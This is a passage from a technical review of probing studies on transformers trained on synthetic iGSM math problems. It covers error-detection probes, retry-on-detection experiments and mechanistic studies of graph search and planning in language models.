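| First wrong variables, can_next, question-last | 75.8 | 70.9 | 57.1 | 62.5 |
| First wrong variables, can_next, question-first | 68.1 | 67.8 | 59.2 | 61.9 |
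| First wrong variables, nece_next, question-last | 52.2 | 42.5 | 42.9 | 47.2 |
| First wrong variables, nece_next, question-first | 51.3 | 59.4 | 50.5 | 57.3 |

Across the difficulties Ye and colleagues tested, the question-last nece probe was correct on 32–49% of the unnecessary variables in medium problems and 17–24% of those in hard problems.

### Needless steps

When the model computes a variable it doesn't need, the nece probe has usually misclassified that variable as necessary. At op 32, the question-last probe correctly classifies 92.0% of all variables in re-asked problems, but only 23.6% of the unneeded ones that the model goes on to compute.

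The question-first results make it less likely that the overlap between the probe's errors and the model's is a coincidence. At op 23, the question-first probe is more accurate than the question-last probe (98.2% against 95.9%), yet it shares more of its model's mistakes (78% against 64%). If the probe's errors were unrelated to the model's, a more accurate probe should share fewer of them.

The percentages for medium problems are less precise than they look. The 449 needless variables at op 23 probably come from far fewer solutions, since a solution with one needless variable often has several. Mistakes within a solution tend to be correlated, which may be why the question-last figure rises from 32% at op 15 to 49% at op 21, then falls to 36% at op 23.

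A more serious problem is that the probe and the model could make the same mistakes for the same reason, even if the model doesn't use what the probe detects. Almost all the needless variables belong to the group that the generator built around the original question. If the nece probe partly detects membership of that group, it would classify the group's unneeded variables as necessary whether or not the model was about to compute them.

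Researchers could check this by comparing variables within the same group, since the solution to each re-asked problem includes only some of the leftover variables. If the probe classified the included and omitted ones as necessary equally often, its output would indicate which group a variable belongs to but not whether the model will compute it. A much higher rate for the included variables would be good evidence that the probe's output and the model's choice of what to compute depend on the same information.

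Ye and colleagues also say that the mistakes are "not merely random from the generation process". This is true but uninformative here, because the models always chose the most probable token in the main test. Every mistake must therefore come from the probabilities that the network computed. Adding some randomness and keeping four candidate texts at a time gave similar results, with 34.7% instead of 35.9% at op 23.

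### Wrong solutions

In incorrect solutions, the can_next probe wrongly labels the first wrong variable as ready in only 24–43% of cases in the question-last format and 32–41% in the question-first format. These results don't support Ye and colleagues' statement that errors "mainly stem from" the model wrongly treating a variable as ready, or as ready and necessary.

The nece_next probe comes closer. It shares about half of the model's mistakes, with 48–59% in the question-last format and 41–50% in the question-first format.

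The probes are still far more likely than usual to be wrong about a variable when the model names it too early. At op 23, the question-last can_next probe misclassifies about 1% of all variables but 29% of the first wrong ones. The nece_next probe misclassifies 0.9% of all false cases but 58% of the first wrong variables.

At op 23 in the question-last format, Ye and colleagues found 669 first wrong variables that were not both ready and necessary. Of these, 667 were not ready, so in almost all of these solutions the model went wrong by trying to compute a variable too soon, not by choosing one that was ready but unnecessary. They don't discuss this pattern, which appears in the counts behind their percentages.

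The nece_next probe tests whether a variable is both ready and necessary, so it should reject every variable that the can_next probe rejects as not ready. But the nece_next probe accepted 385 of the 669 variables, while the can_next probe accepted only 194 of the 667. The probes therefore contradicted each other on at least 189 variables, so they can't both reflect a single, consistent assessment of each variable within the network. The network may hold conflicting information, or the nece_next probe may rely mostly on signs that a variable is necessary and less on whether it is ready.

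"Mainly" might still be right if a mistake counts as explained whenever either probe shares it. At op 23, that would cover 58% to 87% of the question-last mistakes and 41% to 73% of the question-first ones, depending on how much the two probes' errors overlap, which Ye and colleagues don't report.

These tests don't cover some mistakes. The question-last medium model solved 76.8% of problems at op 23, which implies about 950 wrong solutions in 4,096, but the researchers probed only 669 first wrong variables. The rest presumably began with a different kind of mistake, such as computing a suitable variable from the wrong inputs. In Puduppully and colleagues' manatee problem, for example, the number of organs in each manatee should be the number of salivary glands plus the number of ilea. A solution could instead add the number of manatees in the salt marsh to the number of ilea. It would get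 the right result by accident, because there are 21 manatees and each has 21 salivary glands. The variable is both ready and necessary at that point, so even a perfect probe for any of the six properties would not reveal the mistake.

### Explaining a mistake and predicting one

The nece probe can explain a needless step after the fact, but predicting one requires knowing in advance which variables are unneeded. If the probe classifies Film Studio's School Daypack as necessary, the reading alone doesn't show whether that is correct. Ye and colleagues can check it against the dependency graph that the generator recorded. Without that graph, if the probe classifies an unneeded variable as necessary and the solution computes it, the two agree, so comparing them doesn't reveal the mistake.

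The can_next probe conflicts with the solution only when the probe is right and the model is wrong. In that case, the solution names a variable that the probe classifies as not ready, and a reader can treat the disagreement as a warning without knowing the answer. When the probe also wrongly classifies the variable as ready, its reading makes the mistake easier to explain but harder to detect, because there is no disagreement.

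This explains why the two papers differ in emphasis. The original study treats the can_next results as evidence that mistakes come from wrong internal states. The sequel reports that on actual mistakes, the same probe correctly indicates that the variable isn't ready about 60% of the time, and takes this as evidence that the model often "knows" it has made a mistake. The 60% figure supports the sequel's claim better than the original one, which can rest only on the other 40% of mistakes, where the probe wrongly indicates that the variable is ready.

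Even with the dependency graph, researchers would need the false alarm rate to predict the model's mistakes. Suppose they listed every unneeded variable that the nece probe classified as necessary before the first step, and predicted that the model would compute each one. The published results show how many of the needless steps would be on the list, but not how many of the listed variables the model would not compute.

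A rough estimate for hard question-last problems at op 32 assumes that each has 33 variables, like the supermarket problem. The probe misclassifies 8.0% of variables in re-asked problems, or about 2.6 per problem. A correct solution contains 0.44 unneeded variables on average, and the probe classifies 76% of these as necessary, so it correctly predicts 0.34 unneeded variables per problem. If all 2.6 errors were unneeded variables that the probe called necessary, only 13% of these predictions would come true. If half of the errors were necessary variables that it called unneeded, there would be half as many predictions, and 25% would come true.

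The table repeats the calculation for both formats, assuming 21 variables in a medium problem at op 23.

| | Medium, op 23, question-last | Medium, op 23, question-first | Hard, op 32, question-last | Hard, op 32, question-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe errors per problem | 0.86 | 0.38 | 2.64 | 0.92 |
| Unneeded variables per correct solution | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Of these, called necessary by the probe | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
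| Predictions that come true, if all errors are on unneeded variables | 9% | 33% | 13% | 34% |
| Predictions that come true, if half are | 18% | 66% | 25% | 68% |

The estimate also assumes that the probe errs equally often on problems the model solves and problems it gets wrong. If the probe errs more often on the latter, more of the predictions would be correct. The split between the two types of error matters most, and Ye and colleagues could report it from data they already have.

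The probe's output is informative, but most question-last predictions would probably be false because needless steps are rare. A random question about the supermarket problem leaves about 26 variables unneeded. With 0.44 needless steps per solution, the model computes fewer than 2% of them. On the same assumptions, the probe would label 76% of the computed ones necessary and only 4–9% of the others, so a "necessary" label would multiply the odds of a needless step by roughly 8 to 20.

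### Before the first step or during the solution

Ye and colleagues' claim that they can discover some mistakes "before the model opens its mouth" applies only to needless steps. They take the nece reading at the end of the question, before the model has written any of the solution. All the needless steps in this test come from correct solutions, so the readings predict unnecessary work rather than wrong answers.

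The readings for wrong solutions come later, after the model has started writing. If the tenth sentence names a variable too early, the relevant can_next reading comes after the ninth, so it can be used to detect the mistake only just as it happens.

Researchers would need a different probe to forecast wrong answers. They could have the model solve many problems by always choosing the most probable token, label each problem by whether the solution was valid, and train a classifier on the hidden states at the end of the question. They would then have to check that the classifier did better than one that only counted variables or sentences, because the model fails more often on longer problems. Ye and colleagues did not try this. Their probes predict properties of the problem, and they compared those predictions with the model's mistakes afterwards.

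### Using the probe to retry

In the sequel, Ye and colleagues test whether the can_next probe can help a model while it writes. After every sentence, they use the probe to check whether the variable in that sentence was ready. If the output is "not ready", they delete the sentence and have the model write another, this time sampling tokens in proportion to their probabilities. They call this method "retry upon regret" and allow at most ten retries per solution.

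The experiment compares two trained detectors with each other and with a perfect detector that checks the dependency graph directly. The first trained detector is the original V-probe, which makes a rank-8 change to the embeddings. The second makes a rank-32 change and also small adjustments to the attention weights, but trains on only 128,000 texts, 0.25% of the number used to train the medium model. Both trained detectors are about 99% accurate.

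The trained detectors improve accuracy by only about two percentage points on the hardest problems, from 78% to 80% for medium question-last problems at op 23. Beam search, which keeps several candidate texts and continues the most probable ones, does slightly worse even with 32 candidates. The perfect detector does much better. Ye and colleagues conclude that raising a detector's accuracy from 99% to 100% makes a large difference, because a missed mistake makes the solution wrong and a false alarm can cause too many retries.

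The mistakes the probe misses on the model's first attempt can't explain the small gain. In the original study's test at op 23, the can_next probe detected the first wrong variable in 473 of the 4,096 problems. If retrying had fixed all 473 solutions, accuracy would have risen by more than 11 points.

Retrying can make missed mistakes more common, because each retry is another chance for the detector to accept a wrong proposal. Suppose that at a difficult step the model proposes a correct variable with probability p, and the detector accepts a wrong one with probability m. If the model keeps trying until the detector accepts a proposal, and the detector never rejects a correct one, the accepted variable is correct with probability p / (p + (1 − p)m). With p = 0.3 and m = 0.29, this is about 60%, even though the detector rejects most wrong proposals. A repaired solution can also go wrong at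 a later step.

When nearly every step is correct, even a detector with 99% accuracy can easily be wrong in half of its warnings. At op 23, the can_next probe misclassifies 0.8% of the ready variables that the answer doesn't need. If it misclassifies variables in correct solutions at the same rate, and each solution has about 20 sentences, then 15% of those solutions would trigger at least one false alarm. Across 4,096 problems, this would mean about 500 false alarms, slightly more than the 473 correct ones. The error rate could be much lower, however, for variables that the model chooses to compute.

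A false alarm is especially harmful when only one variable is ready. In the easy example, once the solution has computed the two variables given as numbers, the only correct next step is to compute Central High's Film Studio. If the probe wrongly rejects that step, the model can either propose it again, and presumably get the same rejection, or choose a variable that isn't ready.

Ye and colleagues got a much larger improvement by changing the training data. They inserted variables that were not ready into the training solutions, each followed by a marker that cancels it, and trained new models from scratch. The best of these solved about 95% of medium question-last problems at op 23. The models rarely needed the marker. Even when each step of the training solutions had a 20% chance of including a wrong variable, they cancelled fewer than 0.3 variables per problem on average.

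Adding this ability to an existing model was harder. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned models on the 20% version of the data through small additions to their weights, and accuracy at op 23 never exceeded 79%. It reached 88% when they continued training all the weights. They infer that correcting a mistake is a different skill from detecting one, because the model has to revise its calculations to find another step. The perfect detector's success complicates this explanation, because it shows that a model trained only on correct solutions often proposes a suitable step if it gets enough chances and something reliably rejects the bad ones.

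### Detecting errors in pretrained language models

Later studies probe for errors in models trained on ordinary text, whose mistakes are often in arithmetic. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) tested Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, on generated addition problems such as 327 + 471. They trained two probes on the hidden state at the equals sign, one to predict the first digit the model would write and the other to predict the first digit of the correct sum. In the later layers, both probes were right more than 90% of the time, and the second was this accurate even when the model was about to write a wrong digit.

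A disagreement between the two probes signals an error. Most detectors of this kind, and others that predict errors directly, were more than 90% accurate on a set in which half of the model's answers were wrong. Like the can_next detector, this method needs no answer key because it checks whether what the model writes conflicts with what its hidden states encode.

The probes might have done the addition themselves, since the two numbers are also in the hidden states. Sun and colleagues checked this at layer 5, where small neural networks could read the digits of both numbers with 88–100% accuracy, but probes could not yet predict the sum well. They conclude that the probes probably refine partial information the model has already computed about the result. V-probing lacks a comparable check, because the network can keep computing after the name.

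The same study turned addition problems from GSM8K into templates and filled them with new numbers. On 685 solution steps, about half of them wrong, the detectors were 80–90% accurate. Detectors trained only on bare sums still scored over 80%. When the model redid the steps that a detector flagged, it corrected up to 11% of the wrong steps without making any correct ones wrong. The repair rate was modest despite good detection, as it was with iGSM.

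Balanced test sets also make the detectors look more practical than they might be. If a detector is right 90% of the time on both correct and wrong steps, and one step in twenty is wrong, only about a third of its warnings will be correct.

*The Validation Gap* (2025) studies arithmetic problems with inserted errors. For each layer and token position, it trains linear probes for the correct result on 4,000 hidden states from eight templates. In each text, the calculation and the final answer contain the same error. The study argues that models can compute the right result and still fail to notice that the written one is wrong. If so, a probe may detect the information needed to catch a mistake even when the model does not use it.

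*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) looks for other signs of error in how information flows through a network, by mapping which internal features contribute to each step of a solution. On generated arithmetic and Boolean problems, several measurements of these maps are distributed differently for correct and incorrect steps. This approach could in principle detect a step that uses the wrong inputs, which the iGSM probes can't do.

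All of these methods examine a step that the model is about to write or has just written. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) instead tries to predict success before the model begins its answer. A linear probe on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, reached an AUROC of 0.64 (0.5 is chance) in predicting whether a majority vote over five answers would be correct at the model's high reasoning setting. A small neural network reached 0.76. The hidden states therefore contain some information about whether the model will fail, but both predictors were far from perfect.

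A prediction of the final answer would also miss many faulty solutions. On the hardest iGSM problems, Puduppully and colleagues found that 31.6% of their model's correct answers came with an invalid solution. In more than half of those, the format and arithmetic were correct, and only a check against the dependency graph revealed the mistake.

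## Circuits and interventions in transformers that solve dependency problems

A network's hidden states may hold information that has no effect on its output, so a probe can't show whether a list of necessary variables guides the solution. Researchers can test this by changing the hidden states and checking whether the output changes. The most common method is activation patching, and *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) describes its usual form. Researchers run a network on a clean input, which it answers correctly, and on a corrupted input, which it gets wrong. They then repeat the corrupted run with one internal vector copied from the clean run. If the right answer returns, the vector carries information that the network needs for the task.

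With iGSM, researchers could run the easy example once with its own question, about Central High's Backpack, and once with a question about Central High's Film Studio, which requires three variables instead of six. They could then copy the hidden states of the second question into the first run. If the solution stopped after three variables, this would show that those states control which variables the network computes. But the states also encode the new query's name, from which the network could work out its steps one at a time. To test whether the network stores a list of necessary variables, researchers would have to change only what the states encode about one variable, such as whether Film Studio's School Daypack is necessary, without changing the query.

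A brief search found no published intervention on the hidden states of a model trained on iGSM. Ye and colleagues intervened on text instead, by changing the training data and, in their sequel, deleting sentences from solutions. The closest causal evidence comes from other transformers that solve dependency problems.

### Working back from the goal in a tree

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, reverse-engineered a small network that finds paths in trees. Each input lists the edges of a random binary tree with 16 nodes, then gives a goal, which is always a leaf, and the root. The network must write the path from the root to the goal. It has six layers with one attention head each and 1.2 million weights, about a hundredth as many as the iGSM models. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the exact path for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

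At the root, the network may have to choose between two children, only one of which leads to the goal. Starting from the goal is easier because every node has just one parent. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) makes the same point and studies one-layer transformers that write out the path from goal to root before reversing it. Brinkmann and colleagues' network has to trace the path back from the goal without writing it down, and an iGSM model would have to do the same.

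In the first layer, the attention head copies each parent onto the token of its child. A linear probe on the child's token recovers the whole edge with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false detections) of 1.00 after this layer, compared with 0.11 before it. The network also copies the goal to the token where it must predict the next node. In each later layer, an attention head finds the edge leading to the node reached so far and copies that node's parent to the same token. The network has five layers after the first, so it can climb five edges.

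Brinkmann and colleagues tested this account with causal scrubbing, which checks a claim about what a vector represents. If the head in layer ℓ supplies only the node that is ℓ − 1 edges above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees with the same node in that position, even if the trees differ elsewhere. They made these swaps and scored them as (L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random), where L_scrubbed is the loss after the swap, L_random is the loss from uniform guessing, and L_model is the loss of the intact network. A score of 1 means the swap left the loss unchanged, and 0 means the loss rose to that of uniform guessing. For paths of up to five edges, the score was close to 1.

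For longer paths, the network also climbs from other nodes at the same time. It stores these partial paths at tokens that no longer have another use, such as commas, and joins them to the path from the goal where they overlap. Replacing the hidden states at these tokens with states from another tree did not change predictions for paths of up to four edges, but had a minimal effect at five edges and a significant effect beyond that. The network also has a cruder fallback that favors children that are not leaves, which makes its guess better than random.

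These experiments support part of Ye and colleagues' interpretation of the iGSM results. They show that next-token training can produce a backward search from the goal, which the layer-by-layer probes suggest but can't confirm, and that the network's next word depends on that search. They also suggest that a network can both form a finished plan and search again at each step. On a short path, the tree network has the whole route in its hidden state before it writes the first node. After writing that node, it copies the goal to the new position and climbs the tree again. So a network can have a complete plan before the first step without relying on it for the second.

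The iGSM problems are harder to search backwards because a stated variable can have up to four inputs, so the search branches. In the easy example, Film Studio's School Daypack requires both Film Studio's Messenger Backpack and Central High's Film Studio, and the second has two inputs of its own. A single chain that climbs one edge per layer would miss most of the necessary variables. Brinkmann and colleagues also limited their analysis to trees whose edges are listed from the leaves upwards, although they trained the network on shuffled lists. They expect similar mechanisms for other orders, based only on preliminary observations.

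### Sets that grow from layer to layer

A network can handle branching if it stores a set of variables at each position instead of a single chain. Saparov, Kim and He (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, propose that their networks do this. They trained six-layer transformers on directed acyclic graphs with up to 41 vertices and the edges in random order. Given a start and a goal, the network had to name the next vertex on a path between them. They hypothesize that the hidden state for each vertex contains the set of vertices reachable from it within some number of steps, and that in each layer, attention copies the set stored for a vertex on the boundary of the current set and the network merges the two sets.

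A chain of eight variables shows how quickly this could produce all-pairs dependency. Suppose V1 is a number and each variable from V2 to V8 equals the previous one plus 1. Of the 56 ordered pairs, 28 are dependencies. After reading the statements, the network represents only each variable's direct input. Each merge then adds to a variable's set of dependencies the set belonging to the most distant variable found so far.

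| Stage | Variables that V8 is known to depend on | Dependencies known, out of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| After the statements | V7 | 7 |
| First merge | V7, V6 | 13 |
| Second merge | V7, V6, V5, V4 | 22 |
| Third merge | V7, V6, V5, V4, V3, V2, V1 | 28 |

The third merge completes the set because V8 already has V4 on its list, and V4 already has V3, V2 and V1. Moving back one link per layer, as the tree network does, would take six rounds instead of three. The advantage grows with the length of the chain. Five merges would be enough for 33 variables, the number in the printed supermarket problem. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) argues that attention can triple the reach in each layer, which would complete the eight-variable chain in two merges.

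If iGSM models work like this, the level-2 skill that impressed Ye and colleagues would take little computation. Even to complete only V8's set, the network needs the sets of V7, V6 and V4 at the right moments. Any variable might matter before the question appears, so the network would compute dependencies that no answer requires as a by-product of a fast search.

iGSM models can attend only to earlier tokens. If the statement about V8 comes first, the network can't store V8's full set there, because the other seven statements come later. It would have to complete the set at a later token, perhaps one it uses for storage, as the tree network uses commas. Saparov and colleagues avoided this difficulty in their main experiments by letting every token attend to every other. The names appended for a V-probe come after all the statements, so the network could do the last merge or two there, and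 the dep probe would still be right.

To test their hypothesis, Saparov and colleagues altered attention weights one at a time, setting each to zero or to the largest value in its row. They marked a weight as important if this lowered the score of the predicted vertex enough, then looked for earlier weights that affected the important ones. They also changed vertex names and positions in the input to find which facts each important step relied on. They counted a problem as explained if an unbroken series of merges linked every vertex on the path to the output. In 2,000 new problems, this method found merging in almost all cases for the trained networks, but not in an untrained network.

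The evidence is causal only for vertices on the path, so it doesn't establish that the network searches from every vertex. The method keeps only the operations that contribute to the output, so it would discard any sets the network built at vertices the answer doesn't need, and the all-pairs claim depends on those sets. The dep probe does cover pairs that no answer needs, but it can't show that the network uses them. Together, the two results make parallel search in iGSM models plausible, although they come from different networks.

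Saparov and colleagues also found that the merges were often smaller than they could have been, so the doubling in the table is an upper limit on the method's speed. A network trained on searches of up to 12 steps could also solve searches of 13 and 14 steps, but not longer ones.

Their training results give less support to the iGSM reading. A network trained on ordinary random graphs, where the goal is usually one or two steps away, did poorly on searches of only five steps. It learned a general method only when the researchers made all search lengths equally common. Even then, eight-layer networks became less likely to learn the task as the graphs grew, and at 31 vertices bigger networks showed no clear advantage. Yet the dep probe gets about 99% of pairs right in hard iGSM problems, which can have more than 31 variables.

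The training data may explain the difference. Saparov and colleagues' networks learn from one predicted vertex per graph, whereas a network trained on iGSM learns from many predictions that depend on the same graph. Easy iGSM problems are more common than hard ones, but if the generator draws its two operation counts uniformly from 1 to 21, about a ninth of the hard set still has op 15 or more. The network can therefore learn short searches first and still train on many long ones. Saparov and colleagues suggest that training from easy to hard might help.

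### The star graph, where next-token training fails

Next-token training can also fail on a very small search. In *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024), Bachmann and Nagarajan used star graphs, in which several separate chains lead away from a start vertex. The network has to write the path from the start to the goal, which is at the end of one chain. Only the first step requires a decision, because every later vertex has a single successor.

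During training, the network predicts each vertex given the correct earlier ones. It soon learns to continue any chain by following the next edge, which gets every vertex right except the first. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this a Clever Hans cheat, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner. Once the network has learned the cheat, the later vertices no longer provide a training signal for finding the whole path by working back from the goal. Only the first vertex could still provide one, and it is too weak for the network to learn to search. In *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), accuracy on the first choice rose on the training graphs, which the network memorized, but stayed at chance on new ones. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reports chance-level performance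 on star graphs of several sizes.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, repeated the experiment with two chains of five vertices. Networks trained only to predict the next vertex stayed at 50% accuracy, regardless of their size or the amount of data. Networks that also learned to predict the vertex after that reached 100% with half a million examples. In a two-layer network trained this way on a smaller star, the first layer attended to the goal and the second followed the edge back from there. The researchers found no such pattern with next-token training.

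These results are evidence against any general claim that next-token training leads to planning. Whether they count against the iGSM models depends on how often solving an iGSM problem requires a real choice. For comparison, Huang and colleagues in the same study replaced the star with a binary tree that branches at every intermediate vertex, so that following the next edge no longer works. Next-token training then began to succeed and improved with more data and larger networks, although predicting several tokens still worked better in most settings.

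The easy iGSM example is closer to the star than to the tree. An unneeded variable is ready to compute only at the last step, when the query is ready too. A network could therefore write the minimal solution without search by computing whatever is ready and choosing the query as soon as it is ready.

The supermarket problem resembles the tree. Two of its unneeded variables are plain numbers that no other variable uses, so they are ready from the start and stay ready throughout. The network has to pass over at least these two at each of the 18 sentences. It could exclude them just because no other statement mentions them, but other unneeded variables have long chains behind them, some of which must start with something that is ready early or shared with the answer. Unlike the star, problems like this make it useful for the network to keep looking ahead after the first sentence.

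The star task also uses chains of a fixed length, so every training graph requires the same long search, even early in training. In iGSM, the network can begin with problems that take one or two operations, and when several necessary variables are ready, any of them is a correct next step. Saparov and colleagues trained a network on stars of varying size, with only the next vertex as the target, and it performed reasonably on their balanced graphs. This suggests that varied lengths help, though their 883 million training examples may also have helped. None of these studies trained on iGSM, so the explanation remains untested.

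*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026) is closer to iGSM in subject matter. Each prompt defines variables in terms of one another, in a star-shaped graph, and asks for the value of one of them. The researchers fine-tuned two small pretrained models on solutions that ran either forward from the source to the queried variable or in reverse. Both models quickly became nearly perfect with the backward order, which requires no choice of branch. With the forward order, the share of problems solved in one attempt rose steadily during training, but the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeded rose and then fell. By the end, the models were highly confident even when they took the wrong branch.

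iGSM solutions run forward too, so they use the harder order. Ye and colleagues' result is more impressive for that reason, but a correct solution needn't mean that the model has a dependable way to choose between branches. Nguyen and colleagues were mainly interested in the loss of variety under fine-tuning, and their training examples show one successful path through a fork. In iGSM, the order of the necessary steps is random, which should discourage a model from settling on a single continuation.

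Huang and colleagues also tested tasks that, they argue, require working out the whole solution before writing the first token. One task was to find true and false values that satisfy a set of logical clauses. Models trained to predict the next token solved 10.4% of these problems, while models trained to predict seven tokens at a time solved 87.5%. A minimal iGSM solution can be written without working it all out first. If next-token training works poorly on tasks that require a full solution in advance, the high scores on iGSM are somewhat easier to explain by a search repeated at each step than by a finished plan.

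### Values, graphs and plans in pretrained models

Large pretrained models were trained on far more kinds of text than the iGSM models, and studies of their hidden states mostly test different properties. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) studied when a model's hidden states encode the values of variables. They gave nine language models short problems such as A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?, with three worked examples, and trained a separate linear probe for each variable, layer and token position. They probed the hidden states directly, without appending a name.

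The table gives the best accuracy of any probe for Qwen2.5-7B, a model from Alibaba, before and after it begins to write its steps.

| Variable | Before the written steps | During them |
|---|---|---|
| Answer, two operations | 17.9% | 97.4% |
| Answer, three operations | 18.1% | 100% |
| Needed intermediate value, one operation | 47.7% | 100% |
| Unneeded value in the same problem, one operation | 43.7% | 23.7% |

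The model computes most values only as it writes. This is further evidence against Davis's suggestion that a system must have the entire solution before it begins, but it isn't evidence against the system having a list of necessary variables by then. Before the written steps, the needed and unneeded values are almost equally easy to decode, and a clear difference appears only afterwards. Kudo and colleagues suggest that the model may avoid deriving what it doesn't need. But the unneeded variable is always in the same position in both the problems and the worked examples, so the model can ignore it without tracing any dependencies.

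Whether a model computes values early may also depend on its training, since Puduppully and colleagues' network learned to solve short problems without written steps. A model that can write its steps has less need to compute them early, even if it is able to.

Kudo and colleagues copied hidden states from one problem into a run on another, over the tokens of one equation and four layers at a time. Changing the states of the written steps could change the final answer, with the most recent steps having the largest effect, but changing the states of the original problem did not. The steps were already written during this test, so the model could take the values it needed from them. The experiment shows how the model reaches its answer from the steps but not how it selected them, a question that Kudo and colleagues explicitly set aside.

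Zhong, He and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Think with DAGs*, probed for something closer to the dependency graph. Their main problems give facts and rules in plain English, and the researchers turned each problem's proof into a graph. They appended one statement at a time to the facts and rules, averaged the model's hidden states over the statement's tokens, and trained linear probes for three properties: the statement's depth in the proof, its distance from another statement, and whether the two are directly connected. In Qwen3-14B, all three probes did best around layer 25. As in the iGSM models, probes worked better on later layers for statements and links that involve more steps.

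The controls are in some ways better than those for V-probing. The probes did much worse when the model saw only the appended statement, when simple word features replaced the hidden states, and when the researchers shuffled the labels. Zhong and colleagues also left the model's input embeddings unchanged. But as with V-probing, the model may work out the statement's place in the proof only after the researchers append it. The graphs contain only statements that the proof uses, so the probes never had to separate necessary statements from unnecessary ones. The distance probe also excludes pairs in which neither statement depends on the other. The high scores support the general idea that hidden states encode a problem's structure, but the experiments did not test selection or all-pairs dependency.

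Zhong and colleagues then tried to change the model's reasoning. They let the smaller Qwen3-4B write 384 tokens, adjusted the hidden states where it had mentioned statements from the proof, and let it continue. The adjustment moved each vector by at most a thousandth of its length, in the direction that brought the probes' output closer to the correct graph. They tested this on 121 problems that the model had originally got wrong, continuing each three times. Of the 363 continuations, 47 were correct without the adjustment and 63 with it. Repeating the adjustment later in the text raised this to as many as 73. Accuracy hardly changed on 121 problems that the model had originally solved.

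This is the closest to a causal test of a probed reasoning graph, and the gain appeared in all three sets of continuations, but it is only modest evidence that the model uses such a graph. The main text compares the adjustment only with no adjustment, not with random changes of the same size, which might also interrupt a bad line of reasoning. The researchers also calculated the adjustment from the correct proof, so it may have supplied information that the model lacked. They applied it hundreds of tokens into the reasoning, too late to test for a plan made before the first step.

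*Internal Planning in Language Models* found that hidden states retained information about correct continuations that the model did not write, which suggests that models keep more than one possibility open. This would suit iGSM, where several variables can be necessary and ready to compute at once. The study measured mutual information but did not intervene on the hidden states, so a model might retain the alternatives without using them.

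Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that probing results should not be called planning without causal evidence. For example, a probe could predict many future tokens of a model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, even though this requires no planning. They say a model plans for a word or concept if an internal representation of it causes the model both to produce it later and to write a context that leads up to it.

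Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test is the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" because "accountant" follows it. Using auxiliary networks that split the models' computations into features, they found features for "accountant" that were already active before the models wrote the article. Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely where the models had been right, and multiplying them by five made it much more likely where the models had been wrong. Multiplying random features did not help. Only the 14-billion-parameter model, the largest in this analysis, chose "an" reliably. In rhyming couplets, the models often settled on a rhyme ahead of time but rarely shaped the rest of the line to reach it.

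The two conditions translate well to iGSM. In the easy example, the solution computes Film Studio's School Daypack only because Film Studio's Backpack requires it. Suppose that, at the end of the question, the hidden states mark Film Studio's Backpack as necessary. By Hanna and Ameisen's definition, this mark is part of a plan if removing it makes the model leave out the school daypacks, which it would otherwise compute first, as well as the backpacks. If the model still computed the school daypacks, it would have identified them in some other way, such as a fresh search from the query, and wouldn't need the mark even though a probe can read it.
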